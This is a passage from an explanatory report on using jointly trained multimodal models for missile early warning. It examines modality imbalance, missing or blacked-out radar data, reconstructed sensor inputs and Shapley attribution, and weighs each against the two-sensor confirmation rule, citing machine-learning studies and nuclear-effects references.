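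Disagreement can also reveal unfamiliar events, such as the coasting rocket. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MultiOOD*, trained models to recognise actions from video and from optical flow, which records movement between frames. The models made a separate prediction from each input as well as a fused one. The researchers measured disagreement by adding up the absolute differences between the two separate sets of probabilities, so 0 means identical predictions and 2 means no overlap. The average was 0.63 for actions like those in the training data and 1.42 for unfamiliar ones.

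They then trained the outputs to agree on the correct answer and differ on the wrong ones, adding artificial unfamiliar examples. With the model set to accept 95 percent of familiar clips, they measured the share of unfamiliar clips it also accepted as familiar. That share fell from 32 to 11 percent with one detection method on one dataset, but only from 64 to 63 percent with another method on a different dataset.

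Later work has improved on this, but not enough for a warning system to rely on. Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* that the fused prediction for a familiar clip is almost exactly a weighted sum of the predictions from each modality, with a correlation of 0.998 in one test. This pattern breaks down for unfamiliar clips. A detector that combined this signal with two others beat its rivals on average in one series of tests, but still accepted 39.7 percent of unfamiliar clips as familiar.

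Action recognition can also have dozens of possible outputs, so two separate guesses about an unfamiliar clip will often differ. A warning detector may have only "launch" and "no launch", so two uninformed guesses would match about half the time. Dong and colleagues used four datasets that each split one collection into familiar and unfamiliar actions. The simplest detection method did worst on the one with only four familiar actions, though that dataset differed from the others in other respects too.

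Some models are designed to estimate each input's reliability instead. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a drone detector that weights thermal and visible images by their estimated reliability. When researchers blurred the thermal images, three of the detector's four scores fell by less than 1.2 points and the fourth fell from 88.0 to 82.7. But learned reliability weights do not always reflect a fault. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) reports that, in one test on medical data, severe corruption lowered an input's average reliability only from 0.951 to 0.944.

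Whether joint training spreads errors or catches them depends first on whether the training data include conflicts between the sensors. Yang and colleagues deliberately included such conflicts. Sakellariou and colleagues, in the drone study described earlier, paired detections only when their labels matched, so their model had no examples of disagreement to learn from. Developers of a warning model could create conflicts by pairing real radar records of quiet nights with infrared data from test launches.

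A check for disagreement between the sensors can catch a blinded satellite or a faulty radar, but not a wrong label, a gap in the simulator or a simulation fed to both streams, because the inputs then agree. Joint training can therefore protect against the single-sensor faults that the two-sensor rule already covers, while leaving in place the shared errors that defeat the rule.

The last factor is how the system handles conflicting inputs. Yang and colleagues' model gives less weight to the input that doesn't fit and still produces an output. That suits a car, which has to keep driving, but in missile warning it would let one sensor confirm an attack while the other reported nothing.

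## When a joint model relies on one sensor

A joint model can receive data from two sensors and still base nearly every verdict on one of them. *Modality imbalance* is a joint model's tendency to learn from one input type and neglect the other. The second sensor then barely affects the verdict, even when its data are right. This differs from shared errors, which make both sensors wrong together.

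### How one branch stops learning

The simple classifier described earlier adds an infrared part, A, to a radar part, B, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose A is one infrared feature x_A multiplied by a weight w_A, and B is one radar feature x_B multiplied by a weight w_B. Training compares the score with the correct answer y, which is 1 for a launch and 0 for no launch, and then adjusts both weights:

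change in w_A = η · (y − score) · x_A

change in w_B = η · (y − score) · x_B

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The term in brackets is the remaining error, which is the same in both lines because the model has only one score. Once the infrared part has pushed the score close to the right answer, the error is close to zero and the radar weight hardly changes, even if it has learned little. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) derives the same result for networks with a full encoder for each input. When the features meet only at the last layer, this shared error is almost the only connection between the training of the two encoders.

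Suppose every launch has an infrared feature of 3 and a radar feature of 1, and every harmless event has −3 and −1. Both weights start at zero and η is 0.1. The table shows how the score for a launch changes during training. Its last column is for a radar detector trained alone in the same way.

| Training steps | Joint score | Remaining error | Score from the joint model's radar part alone | Score from a separately trained radar detector |
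|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

In this example, the radar is as reliable as the infrared sensor, since either feature alone separates every launch from every harmless event. The only difference is that the radar feature is smaller, so its weight grows more slowly and the infrared part removes the error first. Ten times as much training raises the radar part's score only from 0.61 to 0.67.

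After 100 training steps, the joint model is right about every event in which the sensors agree. If the infrared feature indicates a launch and the radar feature indicates none, the model's score is 0.98. If the two are reversed, the score is 0.02. The radar can neither prevent a launch report nor trigger one, and training did not correct this because the sensors never disagreed in the examples. Separately trained detectors avoid the problem because each is trained to reduce its own error.

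### Experiments that found the effect

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in about 240,000 video clips and tested them on another 20,000. A network using only colour frames was right 72.6 percent of the time. Adding sound and optical flow lowered this to 70.0 percent. A network using only optical flow scored 62.1 percent, and adding sound lowered that to 58.3 percent.

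A joint network could always match the best single-input network by giving the other inputs no weight. Yet the joint networks were usually less accurate than the single-input ones on new clips, despite being more accurate on the training clips. Engineers call this overfitting, which means learning patterns that hold only in the training data. Wang and colleagues blamed the larger number of parameters and the different rates at which the inputs overfit. Joint training did outperform single-input training on a collection of labelled sounds with video, where its mean average precision was 36.5, against 29.1 for sound alone and 22.1 for frames alone.

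A joint model can also beat every single-input model and still learn badly from each input. Peng and colleagues trained a model to recognize 309 kinds of everyday event from sound and video. It was right 49.1 percent of the time, compared with 44.3 percent for a sound-only model and 31.0 percent for a video-only model. They then froze the joint model's two encoders and trained a new classifier on each. Both did clearly worse than encoders trained on sound or video alone, and the video encoder lost more. The joint model's overall accuracy would not have revealed this weakness.

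*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically how a network trained on two inputs can come to rely on one. The network it analyses adds the features from two encoders. The paper calls this late fusion, but it is intermediate fusion by the definitions used here. Training starts from small random weights. Early on, the strength with which an encoder detects a useful feature grows at a rate proportional to the square, or a higher power, of its current value, so a small lead widens quickly. If growth follows the square and one encoder starts 10 percent ahead, it is about ten times ahead by the time the leader has grown ninetyfold. The leader then removes most of the error, and the other encoder stays near its starting point.

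The input with the stronger signal is more likely to win, but the weaker one always has some chance because training starts from random weights. The winner can also differ between categories. The joint model's error rate is roughly an average of the two single-input error rates, weighted by each input's chance of winning. Suppose infrared data are inadequate for 1 percent of events and radar data for 5 percent, and infrared wins 80 percent of the time. The joint model's expected error is then about 1.8 percent, worse than infrared alone. A model that made full use of both sensors might fail only when both were inadequate, which would be 0.05 percent of events if the two sensors' inadequacies were independent. The theorem covers a simplified network and invented data, so it explains how competition can happen but doesn't predict how often it does.

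### Measuring how much each input adds

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that joint training is greedy, meaning that a model comes to rely on whichever input it can learn from fastest and then stops learning from the other. Their networks had one branch for each input, with connections that passed information between the branches, and each branch made its own prediction. To find out how much a branch depended on the other input, they replaced the incoming information with its average over the training data and measured accuracy again. The *conditional utilization rate* is the share of accuracy that the branch loses:

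u(infrared given radar) = (accuracy with both − accuracy with radar only) / accuracy with both.

If a radar branch were right 90 percent of the time with infrared information and 36 percent without it, the rate would be 0.6, the fraction of its accuracy that the branch loses without infrared. In a model that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, Wu and colleagues measured 0.63 for depth given colour and 0.01 for colour given depth, so the model relied almost entirely on depth. Designers of a warning model should want rates near zero in both directions, because each branch would then be nearly as accurate without information from the other.

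Wu and colleagues also gave both branches identical data. Many of the models still relied heavily on one branch, with each branch favored about equally often. Joint training can therefore produce imbalance even when neither input is better.

In one artificial task, each example paired a grey image of a handwritten digit with a coloured one. The colour almost determined the digit in the training data but not in the test data. On the test data, a model trained only on the grey images was right 99 percent of the time, and the joint model only 45 percent. The joint model had learned the colour shortcut so quickly that it learned little from the grey images. A warning model could likewise learn little from its radar data if only its infrared data revealed which attacks were simulated.

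Imbalance reduced accuracy much less on realistic tasks. The ordinary joint models slightly outperformed the best single-input models on gestures and three-dimensional objects, so ordinary testing gives engineers no reason to look for imbalance.

### How common it is in current models

In *BalanceBenchmark*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a model trained to recognise emotions from sound and video. Both of its branches did worse than models trained on one input, and the video branch lost more. The paper also proposes a measure for a whole model, which compares how much accuracy each input adds, averaged over adding it first and adding it second. Suppose a warning model is right 95 percent of the time with both inputs, 93 percent with infrared only, 55 percent with radar only and 50 percent with neither. Infrared then adds 41.5 points on average and radar 3.5, a gap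 of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

General-purpose models that combine a language model with other inputs tend to rely too much on text. *When Language Overrules* (2025) examined this pattern across five input types and ten pairings of model and test. It traced the imbalance partly to data, since text carries more information per unit than images or sound, and partly to design, since the language component has usually trained on far more material than the image component. The tool that the Defense Innovation Unit requested would combine sensor feeds with written intelligence reports. If a company built it on a model of this kind, the reports might outweigh both sensors.

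*Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models* (2026) comes closest to addressing whether one sensor can confirm another. It compares the errors that two joint models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3n, made on faces alone, voices alone, and both together. In both models, errors on the combined input closely resembled the errors on faces alone. When Gemma 3n was wrong on voices alone, it strongly tended to answer "neutral", but that tendency almost disappeared when a face was present. A second sensor is useful for confirmation only if it can correct the first, but adding the voice did not meaningfully reduce the errors that came from the face.

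These models are far larger than a missile detector would need, and none of them processes radar or infrared data. There is good evidence that imbalance is common, but it comes mainly from sound, images and text.

### Disagreement about the cause

Researchers still disagree about why imbalance happens. Wang and colleagues emphasise overfitting, while Peng and colleagues emphasise the shared error. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes imbalance to the tendency of neural networks to settle on simple solutions and to the layers that combine the inputs, where single units respond to unrelated features from both. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same model.

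The disagreement matters because many remedies slow down whichever input the model learns fastest. According to *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), the input a model learns first is not necessarily the one that reduces its error most. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) argues that these remedies rest on a confusion between how quickly a model fits an input and how much that input contributes to correct answers.

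Some researchers doubt that balance is desirable. *PDMP* (2026) argues that joint training should favour the input that performs best by itself. Its method trains a separate model on each input, ranks the models, and adjusts joint training so that the best input dominates. Xu and colleagues compared 17 remedies for imbalance on seven datasets and found that better balance did not guarantee better performance.

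Following *PDMP* may well improve accuracy. If infrared data classify events better than radar data, a model that mostly uses infrared could make fewer mistakes overall than a balanced one. But the two-sensor rule is meant to give the weaker sensor a veto, no matter how often the stronger one is right. A team that followed *PDMP* would be deliberately weakening that veto while its accuracy figures improved.

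### What the remedies recovered

Wang and colleagues trained with a separate loss for each input as well as the fused loss, and weighted each loss by how well training on it carried over to new data. They calculated the weights once before training or updated them during training. Weighting the losses equally instead lowered accuracy on the action clips to 70.8 percent. The method gave sound's own loss a weight of only 0.014, so it did not aim to give the inputs equal influence. It still improved most on actions with a distinctive sound, such as clapping.

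Peng and colleagues slowed the dominant branch instead. During training they estimated each branch's performance and calculated ρ, the ratio of the better branch's performance to the other's. They then multiplied the better branch's updates by 1 − tanh(αρ), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 and α is a setting between 0 and 1. In the infrared and radar example, after ten steps the infrared part alone would score 0.88 and the radar part 0.56, so ρ is about 1.6. With α at 0.5, the infrared updates would shrink to about a third of their size. The error would then fall more slowly, leaving more of it for the radar branch to learn from. Wu and colleagues added training steps that sped up whichever branch had fallen behind.

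The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Remedy | Task | Best single input | Ordinary joint model | Joint model with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted losses, fixed weights (Wang and colleagues) | Actions, from video and sound | 72.6 | 71.7 | 74.7 |
| Weighted losses, updated weights (Wang and colleagues) | Same | 72.6 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| Each encoder trained first (Wang and colleagues) | Same | 72.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
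| Dominant branch slowed, noise added (Peng and colleagues) | Emotions, from video and sound | 52.5 | 51.7 | 61.9 |
| Slower branch sped up (Wu and colleagues) | Digits with misleading colour | 99.1 | 45.3 | 91.0 |
| Slower branch sped up (Wu and colleagues) | Three-dimensional objects | 89.3 | 90.1 | 91.4 |

Much of the gain on the emotion data may have had little to do with balance. Random variation in training tends to help a model cope with new data, and slowing the dominant branch reduces it, so Peng and colleagues also added noise to restore it. Slowing the branch alone gave 59.0 percent, and adding noise alone gave 60.2 percent. Their method added only 1.5 points on the larger collection of everyday events. Newer methods have larger reported gains, and *AIM* (2025) improved accuracy over ordinary joint training by 13.85 percent on the same emotion data and by 7.36 percent on a collection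 of actions with sound.

Wang and colleagues gained nothing by first training each encoder separately, though this seems the natural remedy when one branch learns too slowly. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) suggests that earlier attempts failed because their designers did not understand how the encoders' starting point affects joint training. Its method pauses the encoder that is ahead until the other has caught up. It also found that too much separate training makes an encoder worse at combining with the other. Timing seems to matter during joint training as well. *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025) cites evidence that networks cannot make up for information they missed early on by training for longer.

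A warning system's designers want detectors that work alone, so they might accept the loss of fused accuracy that comes from training each encoder fully. The most important result for them is a limitation reported by Peng and colleagues, who found that even with their remedy, neither branch of the joint model outperformed the best model trained on one input. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) adds that such remedies improve the encoders during training but do not correct the finished model's dependence on one input. No experiment in the table measured whether the neglected input could overrule the dominant one, as the two-sensor rule requires.

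### Why accuracy can hide the loss of a sensor

In the earlier example, two independent sensors each raise a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, so the two-sensor rule produces one false confirmation per million harmless events. A joint model that had learned to ignore radar and rely on infrared would produce 1,000 per million. Its accuracy on harmless events would be 99.9 percent, compared with 99.9999 percent for the two-sensor rule. On a test set of 1,000 harmless events, it would raise one false alarm on average, and about 37 percent of the time it would raise none.

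At the miss rates used earlier, the model that relies on one sensor would even miss fewer real attacks than the two-sensor rule, 5 percent versus 9.75 percent. A team that compared the two systems on a few hundred events could easily choose the one-sensor model.

A score of 0.99 from such a model is based on the infrared data, so describing it as agreement between two sensors would be false. Testers can check for this problem by using the mismatched records suggested earlier for training and counting how often the model confirms a launch when the radar record is of a quiet night. A model that follows the two-sensor rule should never do so.

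### Which sensor would probably dominate

None of these experiments used missile warning data, so any claim about which sensor would dominate is an inference. Infrared seems more likely to dominate if the model's task is to decide whether a launch has happened. A rocket plume is bright and distinctive, so a model should learn to recognise it quickly. Satellites can also view launches around the world, whereas a radar records only objects above its horizon. Many real test launches would therefore produce infrared data but no American radar track, and training on them would improve only the infrared branch.

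A joint model is more likely to rely on radar if its task is to decide whether North America is under attack. Space rockets and ICBMs both have bright plumes, while a radar track shows more directly where an object will come down. Warning radars also follow satellites and debris every day, which provides many harmless examples. But the model may still learn to use the plume first, since the input it learns fastest isn't necessarily the most useful.

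A model trained mainly to detect launches seems more likely to rely on infrared than on radar. It would then be most exposed to errors that begin in the satellites, like the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and an empty radar display would lower its score only slightly. A model that relied on radar would be more exposed to events like the falling rocket body that the Mount Hebo radar reported as a launch in 1979. Because random starting weights can affect which input dominates, retraining the same model on the same data might also change which sensor it relies on, and the crew could not tell from the score.

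## When one sensor is missing, late or degraded

In the simulated launch described earlier, the satellites follow the plume from minute one to minute four, and the radar detects the missile at minute 12. A joint model has no radar data before minute 12 and receives no new infrared data after minute four, so its designers have to choose what it calculates when an input is empty. That choice largely determines whether a warning crew can tell a satellite report from a confirmed attack.

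### Four kinds of gap

A radar input can be empty or unreliable for four reasons:

- *Not yet available.* The missile is still below the radar's horizon. The radar works, and nobody expects it to detect anything yet.
- *Failed.* A receiver, a power supply or a data line has broken, so the radar would report nothing whatever was in the sky.
- *Degraded.* A solar storm, jamming or a fault has removed or distorted part of the data.
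- *Blacked out.* A nuclear explosion at high altitude has filled the air with free electrons, which absorb radar signals.

If a working radar searches the right part of the sky and finds nothing, that is evidence against an attack, and the two-sensor rule relies on it to keep a false alarm from being confirmed. A gap in the data from a missing, late or degraded sensor provides no such evidence.

Satellite coverage can also have gaps. According to Postol (2022), in *A Route to Armageddon*, one of Russia's constellations needed nine satellites for 24-hour coverage and was complete during the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. The absence of plumes over the American missile fields was therefore a reason to doubt an attack. If some satellites had been missing, it might only have meant that no satellite was observing the fields at the time.

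A loss of sensor data with a natural cause can also look hostile. On 23 May 1967 a solar flare disrupted the radars at all three BMEWS sites. The disruption looked like jamming, which counted as an act of war, according to University of Colorado Boulder (2016). UCAR's *1967 solar storm nearly took U.S. to brink of war* (2016) recounts that the Air Force prepared aircraft for war but kept them on the ground after military forecasters explained that the solar storm could disrupt radar. National Geographic reports that it took about ten minutes to identify the cause. The warning satellites of the 1970s were not yet in service, so infrared data could not settle the question. A model that had learned from simulated attacks that radars go silent when an attack begins would have classified the outage as a sign of attack.

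### Radar blackout

Glasstone and Dolan (1977), in *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, explain how an explosion blocks radar. Its radiation knocks electrons off atoms in the air. A passing radio wave sets the free electrons vibrating, and when they collide with air molecules the wave's energy turns into heat. Away from the fireball, most of the absorption happens in a layer about 16 km thick, centred about 64 km up. For frequencies above about 10 MHz, the loss from crossing that layer once is

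A = 0.4 · N · sec i / f²,

where A is in decibels, N is the number of free electrons per cubic centimetre, f is the frequency in megahertz and i is the angle between the beam and the vertical.

A loss of 30 decibels leaves a thousandth of the signal's power. If sec i is 5, a radar at 150 MHz loses that much in one crossing of the layer when N reaches about 340,000, and a radar at 430 MHz when N reaches about 2.8 million. A radar's signal crosses the layer twice, once going out and once returning as an echo, so half those densities would be enough. The normal daytime peak is between about 100 and 1,000. Postol says that Russia chose the frequencies of its warning radars to get the strongest reflections from warheads, and that this left them highly vulnerable to blackout. The American Pave Paws radars use higher frequencies.

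Estimates differ on how long a blackout lasts. Glasstone and Dolan expect a fireball to be opaque to radar for tens of seconds to a few minutes, and the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Capabilities of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) adds that the fireball of a large high-altitude burst can be several hundred kilometres across. Postol argues that a radar like the one on Cape Cod could not search the sky behind such an explosion for tens of minutes, citing Starfish, a 1.4-megaton American test in 1962 at an altitude of about 400 km. Part of the difference may be that Glasstone and Dolan's estimate covers frequencies up to 10 GHz, while warning radars use much lower ones, which ionised air absorbs more strongly. Even a few minutes would matter, since the radar data arrive only two to seven minutes before the president must decide.

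During a blackout, the ionised air can also reflect radar waves, which creates false targets. It bends and delays the signals that get through, so real targets appear in the wrong place. Software that matches plumes to radar tracks would then have unreliable tracks. The explosion can also disturb UHF satellite links for a few minutes if their path passes through or near the fireball. One explosion might therefore interrupt the radar data and an infrared report at the same time, although links at higher frequencies would suffer less.

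### What a model does with an empty input

The simplest way to handle a gap is to fill it with zeros. In the classifier that adds an infrared part to a radar part, an ambiguous infrared record might contribute 0.5, which by itself gives a score of 0.62. The radar feature is 1 for a typical launch and −1 for a typical harmless event, and its weight is 3, so replacing it with zero leaves the score at 0.62. But if the radar input is raw echo strength, a working radar also records zeros when the sky is empty, so the model would treat a broken radar as evidence that there was no missile.

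Engineers can instead replace the missing radar reading with its average in the training data. If 90 percent of the training examples were launches, the average radar feature is 0.8, the radar part contributes 2.4, and the score rises to 0.95. If 90 percent were harmless events, the score falls to 0.13. The radar supplied no data in either case, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of examples the developers assembled.

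A learned placeholder is a list of numbers that stands for "no data". Training adjusts these numbers along with the model's other parameters, which gives the placeholder whatever meaning reduces the error. Many test launches abroad would have an infrared record but no American radar track. If the training set contained many of these launches and few harmless events without radar data, the model would learn to treat missing radar data as evidence of a launch.

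Transformers, which are networks built from attention layers, can leave out a missing input. *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes a mask that excludes it from the attention calculation. The remaining weights still add up to 1, so when the radar data are missing, the infrared data get all the weight.

A degraded input is harder to handle because some of it is still useful. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, built a car system that estimates a variance σ² for each sensor's features and gives less weight to features with a high variance. Without the system's other adjustments, the same calculation for infrared features I and radar features R is

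fused = (I/σ_I² + R/σ_R²) / (1/σ_I² + 1/σ_R²).

Suppose both variances are 1 and both features are 3, so the sensors agree on a launch. The fused value is 3. If the radar works but contradicts the satellites, with a feature of −3, the fused value is 0. If a blackout leaves the radar with a feature of 0 and a variance of 99, the fused value is 2.97. The rest of the model therefore receives almost the same number whether the radar confirmed the launch or could not see it. This is the right behaviour for a car, because the driver wants the best estimate from the sensors that still work.

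Other systems switch to a different path. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) describes a system for cars with three decoders, the parts that turn features into detections. One uses camera data, one uses laser ranging, and one uses both, and a router picks a decoder for each candidate object. *SARFusion* (2026) makes a similar choice based on estimated conditions across the whole scene and evidence about each object. Switching suits the two-sensor rule better than filling gaps does, because the software can record which path produced each verdict. But the software must also show the crew that record. Otherwise, in a raid of 100 missiles, verdicts from both sensors and verdicts from infrared alone might look the same on the crew's screen.

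### Radar data predicted from infrared data

A model can also reconstruct the missing input. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a 3D object detector that, when one sensor drops out, predicts that sensor's features from the remaining ones. It learned to do this from examples in which part of the data was hidden.

In missile warning, this could make a satellite false alarm appear to be confirmed by radar. Suppose satellites mistake a sunlit cloud for a plume while the radar is out of service. The reconstruction network has learned that plumes occur with radar echoes on ballistic paths, so it generates the features of such an echo. The classifier then receives two inputs that agree, and it may report a launch with high confidence, although a working radar would have detected no such echo.

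When a model replaces missing radar data with a prediction g(x) from the infrared data x, its output f(x, g(x)) depends only on x. Prediction errors may sometimes make the two inputs disagree, but those disagreements add no information about the sky. If the predicted radar data always agree with the infrared data, joint false alarms are as common as false alarms from the satellites alone.

A safe use of reconstruction is to have software predict from the infrared track where and when the missile should cross the radar's horizon, store the prediction, and compare it with what the radar measures. The radar measurement can then prove the prediction wrong. The software must keep the prediction out of the verdict until the measurement arrives, and the crew should never see the prediction labelled as radar data.

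### How much accuracy models lose

Ma and colleagues tested a transformer trained on complete pairs of images and text, with the text removed from 70 percent of the test cases. The table compares its scores with those of a model that used only images. The three tasks are scored differently, but higher is better in each.

| Task | Joint model, all data present | Joint model, 70% of text missing | Image-only model |
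|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a film's genres | 55.3 | 31.2 | 35.0 |
| Recognising a dish | 91.9 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Spotting hateful memes | 70.2 | 60.2 | 56.3 |

On two tasks the joint model, which still had text for 30 percent of cases, did worse than a model that had never used text. How early the network combined its inputs affected its performance, but the better choice varied by dataset.

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) separates the loss caused by missing information from the loss caused by joint training. It compares a model trained only on text with a joint model that loses its images when in use. Both then have only text, so any difference between them comes from the joint model's learned reliance on images. Models that combined the inputs through cross-attention had some of the largest losses. A radar outage could therefore leave a joint model worse at reading infrared data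 than a detector trained only on infrared.

The most useful measurements come from cars with real radar. In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, Paek and Kong (2025) combined a camera, laser ranging and radar, and tested the same model parameters with different sensors switched off. The table gives average precision in percent for detecting saloon cars.

| Sensors in use | All conditions | Heavy snow |
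|---|---|---|
| All three | 79.3 | 65.8 |
| Camera off | 77.3 | 65.4 |
| Radar off | 76.4 | 57.1 |
| Laser ranging off | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| Laser ranging damaged but left on | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Laser ranging only | 73.0 | 54.5 |
| Radar only | 47.3 | 56.5 |

Switching off the radar lowered performance by 2.9 points overall but by 8.7 in heavy snow, so an average over ordinary conditions understates how much a sensor matters when another is degraded. The system still performed well without its camera but poorly without laser ranging, which it relied on most.

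Paek and Kong trained the camera's encoder to imitate features from the laser encoder and supervised its distance estimates with laser data, so an error in the laser training data could pass into the camera branch. They present the sensors as independent, and they trained each encoder first and then froze it. But even if the system keeps working after losing a sensor, its sensors' errors may still be related.

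A damaged input can do more harm than a missing one. *Perception Beyond the Visible* reports that adding a corrupted sensor can lower leading systems' scores on a measure of scene recognition by 5 to 16 percentage points. A version that weighted each sensor by its estimated reliability lost only 1.2 points when sensors failed, while a strong competing system lost about 5. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) and *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) report similar weaknesses in a widely used design for cars, and each improves on it by adding parts that compensate for a bad input.

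These tests leave out the failures that matter most in a nuclear attack. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) covers ten types of fault but applies them to one sensor at a time, and leaves correlated failures for later versions. *MuteBench* (2026) tests both missing inputs and gaps within an input. A warning test would need to do the same, because a satellite might lose a plume for a few readings and then recover it. A high-altitude explosion could blind several radars, create false targets and interrupt a satellite link at once. Developers would have to simulate all of this, because no model has data from a modern warning radar in a blackout to train on.

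### Training with inputs removed

The usual remedy is modality dropout, in which developers blank out one input at random during training so that the model has to learn to give the right answer from the rest. Narayanan and colleagues used it to make their car system cope better with the partial loss of a sensor. Paek and Kong went further by training on all seven combinations of their three sensors. This also raised precision for saloon cars from 77.5 to 79.3 percent when every sensor was working.

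Ma and colleagues trained their transformer on three tasks at once: images with text, images alone and text alone. With 90 percent of the text missing, its score on film data rose from 23.1 to 37.3, slightly above the image-only model's 35.0. Without masks that stopped the image-only output from using text, the score was only 23.0. They cautioned that their method guarantees only that a joint model will do no worse than a single-input one, which may not be enough for safety-critical systems. *Fusion or Confusion?*, a later comparison on medical data, found that specialised methods for missing inputs did not reliably outperform a simple baseline.

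Dropout also helps a neglected sensor. In the earlier example of modality imbalance, the infrared part of the model learned fastest, and after 1,000 training steps the radar part alone gave a launch a score of only 0.67. If developers blank out the infrared data in every tenth step, the radar part has to reduce the error by itself in those steps, and its score reaches about 0.91. But the radar still cannot veto the infrared, because the joint score is about 0.95 when the infrared feature indicates a launch and the radar feature indicates none.

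Dropout works against the two-sensor rule in one respect. When developers blank out the radar data for a launch, they keep the label "launch", so training rewards the model for a confident verdict from infrared data alone. That label is right for teaching a model to detect missiles, but for teaching it whether a second sensor has confirmed the launch, the correct label for every such example is "unconfirmed". Developers could train a separate output on that label, but a written rule that checks whether radar data have arrived would be simpler and easier to inspect.

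### What the system has to report

For the two-sensor rule to keep its meaning, the system has to show which sensors contributed to each verdict and treat a missing sensor as no confirmation. A report on a missile that the satellites have detected could take one of these forms:

| State of the radar | Report to the crew |
|---|---|
| Has measured a track that matches the plume | Confirmed |
| Working, has searched the predicted path, no detection | Contradicted |
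| Missile not yet above the horizon | Unconfirmed, with the time when radar data are due |
| Failed, degraded or blacked out | Unconfirmed, with the reason |

The same distinctions apply if the radar has a track and the satellite data are missing. A score of 0.95 at minute two would then look different on the screen from the same score at minute 13, as it should. Paek and Kong's system can display the share of attention each sensor receives, which would help a crew notice that a verdict depends on one sensor. But a large share for radar would not prove that the radar data alone indicated a missile.

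The system also needs a reliable way to tell when a sensor has failed. *M3F-UAV* (2026), a paper on sensing for drones, trains a separate network to label each input as normal or failed before fusion, which is close to the flag a warning system would need. However, the paper simulated some of the failures by covering the whole image, so a radar producing false targets might still pass as normal.

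Judging a sensor by whether it agrees with the other one would be worse. Zhou and colleagues recommend that fusion systems for cars estimate each sensor's reliability, monitor whether the sensors are consistent, and adapt when one becomes unreliable. If a warning system treated disagreement as a sign of failure, a cloud misclassified as a plume in satellite data could cause the system to discard a radar that had correctly detected nothing. The radar's status should come from its own equipment checks and from whether it can still track known satellites, which it does every day, because neither test uses infrared data.

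If the system counts a missing radar as no confirmation, an attacker could explode a nuclear weapon in space to blind the radars, and the system would then withhold confirmation of a real attack, possibly until after the president had to choose. Letting the score rise when the radars go blind would solve that problem, but the system would then also count a solar storm like that of 1967 as evidence of an attack. It would be better to report the explosion separately. The detonation sensors that Nuño and Standley describe could detect it, and a nuclear explosion in space is strong evidence of hostile intent whatever the radars show. The officers would then know that they had an infrared warning, a detonation and no radar data, and could decide how much weight to give that combination.

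## Tracing a fused warning back to its sensors

A joint model gives the crew one score, but engineers can also calculate how much each sensor contributed to it, which researchers call attribution. If attribution were reliable, the two-sensor rule might still work with a joint model, because an officer who saw a score of 0.99 could check that infrared and radar had both contributed before treating the attack as confirmed. According to the Jamestown Foundation article on Chinese early warning, the rule gives up some of the advantages of fusion in exchange for a second, distinct way of identifying a missile. Reliable attribution would make that tradeoff unnecessary.

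### Dividing one score between two sensors

The best-known method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where the problem is to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. It adds the players one at a time, records how much each one changes the payoff, and averages the result over every possible order. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) sets out three conditions that the Shapley value meets. Players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and a player's shares in two games add up when the games are combined. No other way of dividing the full payoff meets all three.

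In a warning model the players are the two sensors and the payoff is the score. Let v(I) be the score from infrared alone, v(R) the score from radar alone, v(I,R) the score from both, and v(0) the baseline score from neither. Two players can join in only two orders, so the infrared value is

φ_I = ½[v(I) − v(0)] + ½[v(I,R) − v(R)].

The radar value, φ_R, swaps I and R. Together the two values equal the rise from the baseline to the fused score.

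Suppose the baseline is 0.01 and the score with both sensors is 0.99. If infrared alone scores 0.90 and radar alone scores 0.02, then

φ_I = ½(0.90 − 0.01) + ½(0.99 − 0.02) = 0.93

φ_R = ½(0.02 − 0.01) + ½(0.99 − 0.90) = 0.05.

The values correctly show that the warning rests almost entirely on infrared. But if each sensor alone scores only 0.05, each value is ½(0.04) + ½(0.94) = 0.49. An officer could easily mistake this even split for confirmation, although neither sensor alone reports an attack.

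The values would also be 0.49 each if each sensor alone scored 0.95. When both sensors have the same score a on their own, the formula gives ½(a − 0.01) + ½(0.99 − a), and a cancels out. An even split therefore doesn't show whether both sensors would have reported an attack on their own or neither would have.

This happens because the Shapley value gives each player half of any effect that they produce only together. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, keep that joint effect as a separate number:

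joint effect = v(I,R) − v(I) − v(R) + v(0).

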